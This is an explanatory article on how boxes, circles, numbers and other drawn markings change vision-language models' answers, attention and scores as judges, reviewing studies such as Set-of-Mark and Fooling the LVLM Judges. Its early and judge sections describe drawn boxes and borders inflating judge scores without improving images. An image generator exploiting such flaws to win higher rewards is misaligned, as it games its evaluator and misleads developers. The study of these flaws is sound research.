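# How visual markings in images affect reasoning and evaluation scores in vision-language models

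## What is a visual marking, and how does a vision-language model take it in?

A visual marking is a box, circle, arrow, dot, number or highlight that someone has drawn into the pixels of an image to point at part of it. Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Alibaba's Qwen models, take images and text as input and produce text. People usually mark an image to show the model which person or object a question is about, but a marking can also change the model's output when the question isn't about the marked region.

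Suppose an image generator is asked for a theatre with three black pianos and produces a picture that doesn't fully match the request. A second model, acting as judge, compares the picture with the request and gives it a score between 0.0 and 5.0. If someone then draws boxes around the pianos, the picture matches the request no better than before, but the score may well change. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test. GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 without boxes to 2.05 with them, though some other judges gave lower scores to pictures with boxes.

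### From pixels to answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement: an image encoder, a small network that compresses the encoder's output and fits it to the language model, and the language model.

Google's Gemma 3 is one example, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model receives an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. The model then averages neighbouring vectors, which shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. A final projection converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width that the language model uses, and these are the image tokens. Other models keep more tokens for an image of the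 same size. *VTCBench* (2025) gives 1,024 for Qwen2.5-VL and 784 for Qwen3-VL.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context the same way as word vectors. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, using both image and text tokens.

Now draw a box. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ViP-LLaVA*, write the operation as

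$$\hat{x} = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)x$$

where $x$ is the old pixel, $p$ the colour of the marking and $\alpha$ its opacity. Only pixels under the marking change. Take a rectangle on the Gemma 3 image that runs from pixel 200 to pixel 480 across and from 300 to 500 down, with a line three pixels thick. It alters about 0.4% of the pixels. Its outline passes through 68 of the 4,096 patches and, after the averaging, through 16 of the 256 cells that become image tokens. The effect need not stay in those 16, because the encoder lets patches influence one another before the language model sees any of them.

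A general-purpose model receives a marking as part of the picture, with no separate signal that it is an annotation. The model processes the marking's red pixels in the same way as those of a red door frame. Some models do have a separate input for regions. *Synthetic Visual Genome* (2025) describes one that gives each region its own special token, with features computed from a mask of the region and from its position.

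A model therefore learns what a marking means from its training data. *CPT* (2021) relied on this when it coloured regions of an image so that a model could pick one out by naming its colour, with no change to the model's architecture or parameters. Solid colour worked better than outlines, and the paper's explanation was that red shirts and blue cars are more common in photographs than red rectangles. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found that a plain red circle steers CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, towards whatever the circle encloses. Only the larger versions of CLIP did this reliably. The researchers also searched a public collection of web photographs for red circles and found a small number.

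*Learning Visual Prompts for Guiding the Attention of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that the same circle does not guide the attention of DINOv2, which was trained on images alone and so had no captions from which to learn that a circle marks something important. Models that have learned this may also have learned other associations with circles. Shtedritski and colleagues found that a red circle around a person made CLIP more likely to match that person with descriptions of a criminal or a missing person, presumably because news outlets use red circles to mark such people.

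An encoder can also lose a thin line, because the deeper layers of encoders such as CLIP tend to drop low-level detail. Cai and colleagues therefore fed their language model features from an early layer, to capture geometric shapes, as well as from four deeper ones. This raised accuracy from 82.4% with single-layer features to 86.0% on Visual7W, a test in which the model must match a description to one of several drawn boxes. Qwen3-VL also passes on features from three levels of its encoder, but its technical report does not test whether this makes the model more sensitive to markings.

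### Four ways of pointing at a region

This literature uses the term "bounding box" loosely. The survey *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (2026) groups coordinates, masks and markers drawn on the image as region input. That grouping is reasonable for studying how to tell a model where to look, but the differences between these inputs matter a good deal for studying what a marking does.

| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
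|---|---|---|
| Drawn box | Pixels under the line | Text of the prompt, size of the image |
| Written box | Text of the prompt, which now holds coordinates | Every pixel |
| Crop | The model receives the region as an image of its own, with or without the full picture | Text of the prompt |
| Attention change | The weights inside the model | Image and text |

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), for example, a written box consists of four numbers for the corners, placed after the words "What is the object in this part of the image". The model has to match the numbers to a place in the image, and it can do so only in the coordinate convention it learned. Qwen2.5-VL uses positions in pixels, while Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1,000, on which the rectangle above would run from 223 to 536 across and from 335 to 558 down.

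Vision-language models can score differently when a box around an object is drawn on the image than when it is written as coordinates in the prompt. Cai and colleagues tested both formats on ViP-Bench, their set of 303 questions about marked regions. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 45.3 with coordinates and 39.2 with drawn boxes, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 47.1 and 41.8. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B also did better overall with coordinates (44.8 against 41.6), but it did better with drawn boxes on questions about relations between objects (51.8 against 44.6). ViP-LLaVA-7B, which Cai and colleagues had trained on some 520,000 images with markings, scored 48.4 with drawn boxes. These models date from 2023 and their absolute scores are long out of date, but the results still show that the effect of the format depends on training, so a result for coordinates can't be assumed to hold for drawn boxes.

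Crops differ from both, in two ways that pull against each other. A crop throws away context. On a task where CLIP had to match the names of a bird's parts to points on a photograph, Shtedritski and colleagues got 58.2% right by circling each point and 25.5% by cropping around it, with chance at 8.2%. But a crop can also bring in something new. Models often shrink a large image before encoding it, and a crop from the full-size original restores detail that the shrinking destroyed. A grid or a labelled dot placed on the image that the model already receives cannot do this. As *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) argues, it can change only how the model uses its input. (The argument covers markings computed from that same image. If a person or a detector has studied the original and then draws the box, the box carries their judgement about where the object is, which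 is new information.)

Some edits fall between marking and cropping. *Loud and Clear* (2026) tests a "whiteout" that blanks everything outside the chosen regions of a document page. This removes the surroundings, as a crop would, but keeps the page's size and number of image tokens the same.

Changing the attention weights leaves the input unchanged and requires access to the model's internals. In the usual method, attention knockout, a researcher blocks information from chosen tokens and observes how the output changes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, used average values instead because they considered a hard zero an artificial state that might itself disturb the model. Such experiments can show that a model needs information from a region, but not whether a red rectangle would make it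 use more of that information.

Drawn boxes are easiest to confuse with box coordinates in grounded reasoning, where a model names or marks the image regions it relies on as it works towards an answer. In *Thinking with Images as Continuous Actions* (2026), the model produces the coordinates of a useful region, software crops that region, and the model answers from the original image plus the crop. The literature calls this a bounding box, although no box is drawn on the image. Similarly, the Visual-CoT training data contain box annotations of the relevant region for each question, which *CropVLM* (2025) used to train a network that crops images. Hwang and colleagues cite the work behind that dataset to support their suggestion that drawn boxes guide a judge's attention, but the support is indirect at best because the dataset's boxes are annotations, not marks drawn on the images.

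### Attention, chain of thought and judge models

Attention is the step at which a language model draws on earlier tokens. To produce the next word, the model compares the current position with every earlier token and gets a relevance score $s$ for each. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and then mixes the contents of the tokens in those proportions.

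An invented image has just four tokens, showing sky, roof, dog and grass, and the question is about the animal. If the scores are 0, 0, 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.08, 0.08, 0.61 and 0.22. If a box round the dog raises the dog token's score from 2 to 3, its weight rises to 0.81 and the other weights fall, even though the sky, roof and grass have not changed. A researcher who knocks out the dog token instead sets its score to minus infinity, so its weight falls to zero and the weight of grass rises to 0.58.

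The box could also change the mixture without changing these weights. Even if the weight on the dog's token stays at 0.61, that token now contains some information about the red line as well as the dog.

Real models repeat the operation in every layer, and within each layer in many parallel units called heads, which do different jobs. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) identifies heads that attend mainly to the patches of the object the model is currently describing. Other heads don't, so "the model's attention" is always an average or selection over heads and layers. Some recent models don't have a full set of attention weights in every layer. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three layers of linear attention for every layer of ordinary attention. Linear attention uses less computation and keeps a running summary in place of the full set of weights.

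A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model repeats the attention step for each token it writes, so it attends to the image only a few times if it replies with just a number, but hundreds of times if it writes two paragraphs first. A longer chain of thought therefore gives a marking more chances to affect the answer. The text also becomes input for the tokens that follow. Once the model has written that all three pianos are present, it can base the final score on that sentence instead of the picture.

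A judge model is a vision-language model that scores or compares outputs, in this context mostly generated images. Judging differs from ordinary question answering in the prompt. Hwang and colleagues told their judges to rate quality, coherence and relevance to the instruction and to return only a number. In a second version, they asked for detailed reasoning first. Developers use such scores to compare image generators and as a reward signal in training them, so score inflation, a rise in score from a change that does not improve the image, can reward generators for making such changes.

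### Attention, answers and scores can move separately

A marking may change how much weight the model gives a region, what the model answers, or what score a judge assigns. Any one of these effects can easily occur without the others.

Attention can shift without changing the answer, because the model may already have been right or the region may have too few pixels to settle the question however much attention it gets. A region can also get heavy attention and contribute little to the answer. Kim and colleagues, who studied models naming the main object in a picture, found no significant correlation between how strongly a head attends to the image and how much it contributes to the answer. Attention and contribution did correlate for individual image tokens (0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), but many high-attention tokens were unnecessary and a few background tokens mattered. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026)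 found that choosing where to zoom in by average attention selected a corner of the image for 98–100% of questions in four of five models, though the answers were presumably elsewhere.

A marking can change a model's answer without much changing where the model attends, because it changes what the image tokens contain. A number beside an object gives the model something to read, and a red circle adds whatever the model associates with red circles. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) found that drawing a box left the pattern of attention heads essentially unchanged, so we can't assume that a marking redirects attention.

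Scores are even further removed, because a judge's score has no single correct value. A judge might count the pianos exactly as before but add half a point because boxes look like the output of a successful object detector. The boxes might also help it count more accurately, notice that a piano is missing, and lower the score, which would be an improvement. Black borders and extra brightness, which don't point to anything, also raised many of the scores in Hwang and colleagues' tests, so a higher score for a boxed image doesn't prove that the judge looked harder at what was in the boxes. To show that boxes inflate scores by guiding attention during reasoning, an experiment would have to show that attention shifts, that this shift changes the reasoning, and that the changed reasoning leads to the higher score.

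## When does a marking improve a model's answer?

In 2023, Shtedritski and colleagues used a red circle to get CLIP, which only scores whole images against captions, to do a job for which nobody had trained it. They wanted it to find a single object in a photograph from a description such as "fourth dog from the right", a task that the field calls referring expression comprehension. Their procedure has four steps:

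1. An object detector proposes candidate boxes, one for each object it finds.
2. For each candidate, software makes a fresh copy of the photograph and draws a red circle around that candidate only. Ten candidates give ten copies that differ only in where the circle is.
3. CLIP scores every copy against the description.
4. Software subtracts from each score the average that the same copy gets across all the descriptions in the dataset, then picks the copy with the highest result.

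In symbols, the chosen candidate is

$$\hat{a} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\left[s(i_a, t) - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s(i_a, q)\right]$$

where $i_a$ is the copy with a circle around candidate $a$, $t$ the description, $s$ CLIP's score and $Q$ the set of all descriptions. The subtraction corrects for things like faces, which tend to score highly whatever the text. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the description is "brown dog", and that the copy with a circled face scores 0.30 and the copy with the circled dog 0.28. If the face averages 0.29 across all descriptions and the dog 0.22, the corrected scores are 0.01 and 0.06, and the dog wins.

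The table compares the circle with the crop-based version of ReCLIP, an earlier system that gave CLIP a crop of each candidate instead. The figures are the percentages of descriptions for which the chosen box overlapped enough with the true one.

| Test set | Crop | Red circle |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people | 43.5 | 58.6 |
| RefCOCO, other objects | 39.0 | 39.9 |
| RefCOCO+, people | 50.1 | 63.9 |
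| RefCOCO+, other objects | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| RefCOCOg, all objects | 57.2 | 58.9 |

Almost all of the circle's advantage is on people. It gains at most 1.5 points on other objects and doesn't help much with descriptions that depend on relations. With hand-written rules for words like "left" and "bigger", ReCLIP reached 47.1% on the non-person objects in RefCOCO, well ahead of the circle.

Circles also worked better than other shapes. On the task that used the names of bird parts, circles averaged 33.5% across colours and sizes, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Red was the best colour for a circle, though purple is rarer in photographs and should stand out more. Shtedritski and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned to respond to red circles from its training data, since people often use them to annotate photographs.

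The evidence that CLIP learned about markings from its training images is suggestive. The researchers filtered 6 million photographs from a collection that formed part of CLIP's training data, looked through the 10,000 most likely candidates by hand, and found 70 with drawn markings. They also tested OpenCLIP, a later copy of CLIP that other developers had trained on five times as many images. With an encoder of the same size, OpenCLIP scored 33.9% on the bird task, compared with CLIP's 47.9%. The researchers suspect that OpenCLIP's developers had filtered the training images for attractiveness and so removed many annotated ones. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the marked photographs.

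To measure how strongly CLIP associated the circle with criminals, Shtedritski and colleagues had it sort 1,352 cropped photographs of people into a positive category ("honest person"), a neutral one and a criminal one. The best-performing version of CLIP put 29.8% of the photographs in the criminal category without a circle and 47.9% with one. The share in the positive category fell from 22.7% to 1.6%. On synthetic faces, the criminal share also rose, from 63.9% to 80.9%, though it fell slightly for one of the five versions. A marking can therefore help a model find a person while distorting what it outputs about that person.

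### Numbered regions

A circle marks one object at a time, so a user needs a separate copy of the image for each candidate. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) marks them all in one image. A segmentation model first divides the image into regions that correspond to objects or their parts. Software then prints a number on each region, starting with the smallest. It puts each number at the point farthest from the region's edges, leaving out any area that a smaller region covers, so that the number for a table doesn't land on a cup. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, receives the marked image and answers with a number, which software matches to its region.

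On descriptions from RefCOCOg, GPT-4V found the right object 25.7% of the time when it had to write box coordinates and 86.4% of the time with Set-of-Mark, which adds numbers to regions of the image. Much of this gain probably has little to do with seeing better, because Set-of-Mark also changes the form of the answer and adds another model's work. Instead of writing four accurate coordinates, which it did badly, GPT-4V only had to choose among numbered regions that a specialised segmentation model had already outlined.

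GPT-4V's results depended a good deal on how well the other model outlined the regions. When Yang and colleagues replaced the automatic regions with ones that human annotators had outlined, the average overlap between GPT-4V's chosen region and the true one rose from 75.6% to 90.1%. In a separate task, matching caption phrases to regions, adding boxes to the numbers and coloured regions raised accuracy from 84.4% to 89.2%. GPT-4V had no programming interface at the time, so the researchers entered every image into ChatGPT by hand and kept their samples small. The caption task had 274 phrases, so the gain amounts to about 13 phrases. The RefCOCOg sample had 177 objects, which gives a margin of error of around five points. A gain of 60 points is well outside that margin, but the sample is too small to rank GPT-4V against specialised systems that scored about 86%.

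Two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the numbers. Yang and colleagues speculated that GPT-4V did better because of its scale and its training on labelled figures and charts. Even GPT-4V sometimes matched a number to the wrong object. In one photograph, the number for a backpack sat on the wearer's upper body, and GPT-4V gave it as the wearer's number. Numbers can also be a poor choice of marking when the image already contains many numbers, as a page of arithmetic does.

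### The right box and the wrong box

If the quality of the regions matters this much, a misplaced box should help less than a well-placed one, or even do harm. *Perceive-to-Reason* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on V-Star, a set of 191 questions about details in high-resolution photographs, such as the colour of a distant bicycle or which side of a road a chair is on.

The method runs the same model twice. In the first pass, the model reads the question and writes coordinates for boxes around the relevant objects. Software then draws the boxes on the photograph and crops up to three of the boxed regions. In the second pass, the model receives the marked photograph, the crops, the question and a one-sentence note that the key regions have been highlighted and cropped. It doesn't receive the written coordinates.

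Li and colleagues applied the method to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, before and after training the model to work in two passes. They trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, so the model got no examples of where the boxes should go.

| Model | Ordinary step-by-step prompt, no boxes | Boxes the model chose | Ground-truth boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 81.7% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
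| After training | 84.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% |

After training, the model's own boxes worked almost as well as the ground-truth boxes from V-Star's human annotations. The half-point gap is one question out of 191. Random boxes lowered accuracy, but much less in the trained model than in the original.

A random box comes with the same kind of red line, crop and prompt as a correct box, but it does not help. The gain therefore depends on the box being in the right location. Some of the harm may come from the prompt, which describes an irrelevant region as a key one.

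The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the drawn line from that of the crop. The crop is less likely than usual to have helped by restoring detail lost when the photograph was shrunk, because the model accepted images of up to about 4.2 million pixels in these tests and a V-Star photograph of average size has about 3.6 million. But the crop also shows the region without its surroundings, and that alone could account for the gain. Separating the two effects would require running the second pass with only the marked photograph, and again with only the crops.

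The same doubt applies to *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (2026). Every small model in this study was most accurate with boxes, and the advantage over the conditions without boxes was statistically significant. But the inputs with boxes also used fewer tokens than the full image. Drawing a box on an image doesn't reduce its token count, so the models presumably received crops.

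Even a box in roughly the right place can mislead a model. In one of Li and colleagues' failure cases, the model was asked where a river was in an aerial photograph. It found the river but boxed only part of it, near the top left corner. In the second pass, it cited the red box's position as evidence and answered that the river was in the upper area, when it ran down the left side. A model can also misinterpret the evidence after finding it. In another case, the crop showed exactly the right clock face, but the model still misread the hour.

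Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, also found that the benefit of markings depends on their location, although their system, SelfMark, changes no pixels. The model predicts where dots, routes or lines should go, and a small network produces vectors like those the image encoder would produce for the same markings drawn on a blank canvas. The model then reads these vectors alongside the ordinary image tokens. For boxes, SelfMark uses crops instead. Removing the added vectors reduced accuracy to about the level of the baseline, so the trained model relies on them. When the researchers supplied markings in the correct places, accuracy reached 99.1% on planning routes and 99.8% on tracing lines. These two figures show that the model can read a marking, but they don't establish that markings help it reason, because the correct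 route through a maze is already the solution.

### Do newer models still benefit?

GPT-4V is long out of date, and a newer model might not need the same help. *Set-of-Mark* style prompting did carry over to GPT-4o, however. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) marked small patches of an image and had the model label what each patch belonged to. The choice of marking made little difference, but accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers left out the crops that accompanied the marked image. This setting is harder than the original one because the patches were smaller than Yang and colleagues' regions and didn't necessarily match whole objects.

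Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, using five more recent models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and two open models, Qwen3-VL-30B and InternVL3.5-38B. They drew 1,000 simple computer-generated scenes with and without markings. The question, the correct answer and the prompt stayed the same, and the markings didn't reveal the answer. In the counting task, for example, the model had to count the triangles among up to 47 assorted shapes, and the marked version had a number above every shape. Unlike Set-of-Mark, these markings don't change the form of the answer, because the model has to give a count either way.

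Adding numbers to the images raised counting accuracy in all five models, by 6 to 17.5 points. Claude Opus 4.7, which got 72.0% right on the clean images, still gained about 6 points. Numbers also added between 9 and 23.5 points across six Qwen3-VL models from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the gain did not shrink steadily as the models grew.

Other markings on the same scenes helped much less. Averaged over the five models, numbers added 11.3 points to counting accuracy and grey shading inside the shapes added 1.7, while a grid of faint lines lowered accuracy by 4.1. A marking therefore has to suit the task as well as be in the right place. Shading helped more when the model had to compare areas or angles. Shading the inside of each angle reduced how often Gemini mistook an angle for the one on the other side of its two lines, from 18.4% of cases to 8.5%. GPT-5.4 mini did not improve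 (13.3% without shading, 13.8% with it).

Chen and colleagues also looked at how the models counted. On clean images, Gemini numbered the shapes itself in 52% of its responses and went through them by row or column in another 31.5%. GPT-5.4 mini did either in only 15.5% of its responses and otherwise used vague phrases such as "the upper-left one". When the numbers were in the image, Gemini referred to them in every response and GPT-5.4 mini in 86%. GPT-5.4 mini gained about 17 points from the added numbers and Gemini gained 6, which suggests that they help most when a model has no good way of keeping track by itself.

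The researchers go further and argue that most counting errors come from losing track of shapes, not from misreading them. They note that Claude counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5% of the time and classified a single cropped shape correctly 95.9% of the time. These figures don't quite support the conclusion, because an average scene has 19 shapes, and a model that misclassified 4.1% of them independently would classify all 19 correctly in only 45% of scenes. The true error rate per shape may be lower, since the check used a shape from the class being counted whenever the scene had one, and those shapes may be harder to classify. Even so, misread shapes could account for many of the wrong counts, and numbers might help partly by getting the model to examine each shape in turn.

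Another task asked the models to put a set of clock faces in order of time. The clean clocks had tick marks but no numerals. Average accuracy was 23.9% without numerals, 25.3% with two, 31.8% with four and 38.0% with all twelve. Claude, though strong elsewhere, read only 10.6% of the clean clocks to within five minutes, and 28.6% of those with numerals. GPT-5.4 mini was accurate on the clean clocks whenever it stated a time, but it gave no time for 34% of them. With numerals, that fell to 12%. Chen and colleagues think the numerals give the model fixed reference points. The models may also have seen more clocks with numerals in training, and the results fit either explanation.

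The size task, in which the models had to rank all 4 to 13 shapes in a scene by size, left less room for improvement, at least when scored by pairs. Claude already put 96.8% of pairs in the right order on the clean images, and shading raised this to 97.4%. The remaining errors were mostly between shapes of nearly equal size.

All these scenes are computer drawings, and the program that placed the markings had the exact position of everything in them. In practice, a model or a detector has to decide what to mark. Chen and colleagues tested this with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They gave it 100 questions about street maps, a script for drawing markings, and instructions for choosing between numbers, shading, a grid and no marking. The agent marked 57 of the maps. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 70.1% on the 41 questions where it chose numbers and from 92.5% to 96.7% on the 13 where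 it chose a grid. On the 43 maps it left unmarked, accuracy stayed at 86.0%. Over all 100 questions, accuracy rose by about four points, which is small for a sample of this size, and the written instructions may have contributed by making the agent work more methodically.

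## Does a drawn box change where the model looks?

A box in the right place can improve a model's answer, and the obvious explanation is that it draws the model's attention to what is inside. Testing this requires measuring attention to that region in the same image with and without the box. Researchers have several ways to measure attention but have rarely made this comparison.

### Measuring attention to a region

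Relative region attention is a region's share of the attention paid to the image, divided by its share of the image's area:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} a_i \,\big/\, \sum_{i \in I} a_i}{|B| \,/\, |I|}$$

Here $I$ is the set of all image tokens, $B$ the tokens inside the region and $a_i$ the attention weight on token $i$. A region with 4% of the image tokens and 12% of the image attention scores 3. If the model spread its attention evenly over the image, the region would score 1.

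*LOCUS* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the numerator of this fraction, the share of attention that falls inside the box, and calls it Attention-in-Box. The region above scores 12% on this measure. A region that covers half the image and gets 12% of the attention scores the same, although its relative region attention is only 0.24. Attention-in-Box works well for comparing two models on the same images and boxes, as *LOCUS* does, but not for comparing regions of different sizes.

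Dividing by area can let small objects dominate an average over many images, because a region with 4% of the patches can score as high as 25, while one that covers half the image can score at most 2. It is also harder to decide which tokens are inside the box when the object is small. Tao and colleagues count a grid cell as inside if the box touches it at all, so the region for a tiny object includes a good deal of background. When the box is drawn on the image, the region also includes the patches under the line, so the measure mixes attention to the object with attention to the red line around it.

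Both figures depend on which heads the researcher averages, and how. Suppose one head puts 40% of its attention on the image, and 5% of that on the same 4% region. Another head puts 2% of its attention on the image, and 75% of that on the region. Adding up the raw weights first gives the region a share of 8.3% and a relative region attention of 2.1. Calculating the share for each head and then averaging gives 40% and 10. Tao and colleagues average the raw weights, so heads that attend heavily to the image count for more.

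Some image tokens, known as attention sinks, get a lot of attention but carry little information. If a sink in the corner takes half of the image attention and the rest is spread evenly, the other regions each score about 0.5, even though the model isn't avoiding them. Comparing the same image with and without a box removes most of this problem, if the box doesn't change the sink.

The measured difference in attention also depends on which layers are examined. *LOCUS* trains a model to locate a small crop within the photograph it came from. On V-Star, the set of questions about small details, the trained and untrained models put similar shares of attention on the relevant object in the early layers. The trained model's share was higher from about layer 19, so an average over all layers would understate the difference.

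Finally, researchers must choose which token to measure attention from. Tao and colleagues use the position that produces the first token of the answer. Kim and colleagues traced where image information enters the text when LLaVA-1.5-7B names the main object in a picture. It went almost entirely to the tokens that open the assistant's turn, including the last one before the answer. Keeping only those routes preserved 97.7% of the answer's score, and the words of the question received no significant amount of image information. Measuring attention from the question in that model would therefore have missed where image information enters the text.

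### The same image with and without a marking

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, from December 2024, contains the most detailed head-by-head comparison. The researchers used PointQA, a set of counting questions in which each question refers to a region of the image and the answer is a digit from 1 to 7. They asked three kinds of question:

- a general one, such as "How many objects are there?"
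- one that named the object, such as "How many people are in the picture?"
- one with a broader word, such as "How many beings are there?"

They asked each kind of question with and without a coloured box on the image, giving six conditions. For every attention head, they recorded the average attention over 5,700 samples from the answer position to the whole image and to the tokens inside the region.

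Heads that had attended little to the image still did so after the box was drawn, and attention to the boxed region did not rise. However, attention to the image was somewhat higher when the question was general and the image had a box. Naming the object had a clearer effect and activated heads that were inactive for the general question with a box, such as head 12 in layer 30. The broader word had little effect.

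This result is evidence against the idea that a box draws attention to itself, but it is weaker than it looks because PointQA is a poor test of that idea. The box tells the model what to count, but the model then needs the rest of the image to count all the people. By the time it produces the digit, extra attention to the boxed person may be of no use.

The researchers also judged the result from heatmaps of all the attention heads, where a change in a few heads is easy to miss. All nine models belong to the LLaVA family. The figures for attention inside the region exclude LLaVA-1.6, because its image processing makes the region's tokens hard to track.

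*Reaching Is Not Finding* (2026), a more recent comparison, did find a shift. It studies aerial navigation, where a model uses landmarks to find a target in a view from above. The researchers drew outlines around the landmarks and measured attention from the words that name each landmark in the text. Of those words' visual attention, 27% fell inside the outline when it was drawn and 13% fell in the same region when it wasn't. The outlined regions cover 11% of the image, so relative region attention was about 2.5 with the outlines and 1.2 without. This held both for a model fine-tuned on the task and for one that wasn't.

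The two results may be compatible. The aerial study measured attention from a landmark's name, and the PointQA study measured it from the position of a digit. Naming the landmark makes its outline relevant to the text, whereas the general PointQA question doesn't name anything. A marking may redirect attention mainly when the text refers to what is marked, though neither study tested this directly. The studies also used different tasks, models and shapes, any of which could explain the difference in results.

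*Reaching Is Not Finding* also tests whether the outlines affect the output. The researchers shifted the drawn outline by 40 metres on the ground and left the image, the instruction and the visible target unchanged. The box that the fine-tuned model predicted for the target moved with the outline, and the model did worse than one fine-tuned without any drawn landmarks. The outline's position therefore affected the answer, but this doesn't establish that it did so by changing the model's attention. The fine-tuned model had learned to locate targets relative to the outlines and could have used their position in other ways.

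No published study seems to compare attention on the same image with and without a drawn rectangle in a current general-purpose model. Outside researchers can't make this comparison on closed models, because companies such as OpenAI don't release the attention weights. GPT-4o's scores as a judge of indoor scenes rose when Hwang and colleagues drew boxes, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its attention moved.

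### Moving attention without drawing anything

With open models, researchers can also change the attention weights directly. Gandikota and Bau (2026) did this in *Gaze Heads*, using six-panel comic strips and Qwen3-VL-8B. They wanted to find which of the model's 1,152 attention heads attend to whatever the model is describing.

They took 500 strips and asked about each panel in turn: what is happening in the first panel from the left, the second, and so on. For each head, they recorded how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to each panel. The head's gaze score is the average attention on the panel that the question was about,

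$$G = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,j}$ is the attention on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the right panel every time scores 0.30, and one that ignores the image scores close to zero.

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the six panels would score 0.17 whatever the question, so the score doesn't measure tracking alone. But Gandikota and Bau also checked the 100 highest-scoring heads while the model described a strip freely. The attention of these heads moved from panel to panel in step with the text, while the attention of 100 other heads chosen at random did not. The 100 gaze heads make up 8.7% of all heads and are concentrated in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

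The researchers changed the relevance scores in those heads so that all of their image attention went to one chosen panel, then asked the model what the main event in the strip was. A judge model, which had to pick one of the six panels, matched the answer to the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting random other heads gave 14.6%, and redirecting every head at once produced gibberish. When the researchers switched the target every 50 tokens, the model kept numbering its panels 1, 2, 3 but described whichever panel they had chosen.

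The method also worked on ordinary photographs. Gandikota and Bau pointed the heads at the region inside an object's bounding box and asked what was there. The answer named the right kind of object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. For small objects the figures were 61.7% and 18.6%.

This is causal evidence that attention can determine what a model describes, but it isn't evidence about drawn boxes, because no input included a rectangle, even in the photograph test.

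The intervention is also far stronger than anything a drawn box is likely to do, so we can learn little from it about the effect of a smaller increase in attention. In the earlier example, the region had 4% of the patches and 12% of the attention. If a drawn box raised the relevance score of each token in the region by 1, the region's share of attention would rise to 27% and its relative region attention from 3 to 6.8. Gandikota and Bau's method raises the share to 100% and the relative region attention to its maximum of 25.

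Gandikota and Bau repeated the procedure on other models. The table shows how often the answer matched the chosen panel, using the number of heads that worked best for each model.

| Model | Gaze heads moved | Other heads moved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
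| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The coloured box had little effect on attention in the LLaVA models, which are also among the models that respond worst. If they lack the attention heads that steer a description towards a region, we can infer little about Qwen3-VL from a null result in LLaVA.

Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that such heads develop only when developers train the image encoder together with the language model, and they list both LLaVA models as having frozen encoders. However, *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* lists LLaVA-1.6, another name for LLaVA-NeXT, as trained in full. If that is correct, LLaVA-NeXT is a counterexample.

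### Are these heads special?

A high gaze score and a successful intervention don't prove that the model normally relies on those heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested this by searching for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways, including Gandikota and Bau's. The searches combined two kinds of question (about a panel's position or finding a named object), three places to measure attention from (the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the generated answer) and two sets of images.

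Which heads ranked highest for looking at the image depended heavily on the search method. When Kadir and Sonntag split the same data in two and searched each half, the two lists of 100 heads shared 96 to 99. Changing the set of images left a median of 84 in common, changing the kind of question left 55, and changing the token from which they measured attention left 49.

They then gave each set of heads two tests. The steering test used a grid of four photographs and a question with four possible answers. The researchers forced the heads to attend to the photograph with the right answer, and then to one with a wrong answer. The score was the probability of the right answer in the first case minus its probability in the second. For example, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55 (invented numbers) would give a score of 0.15.

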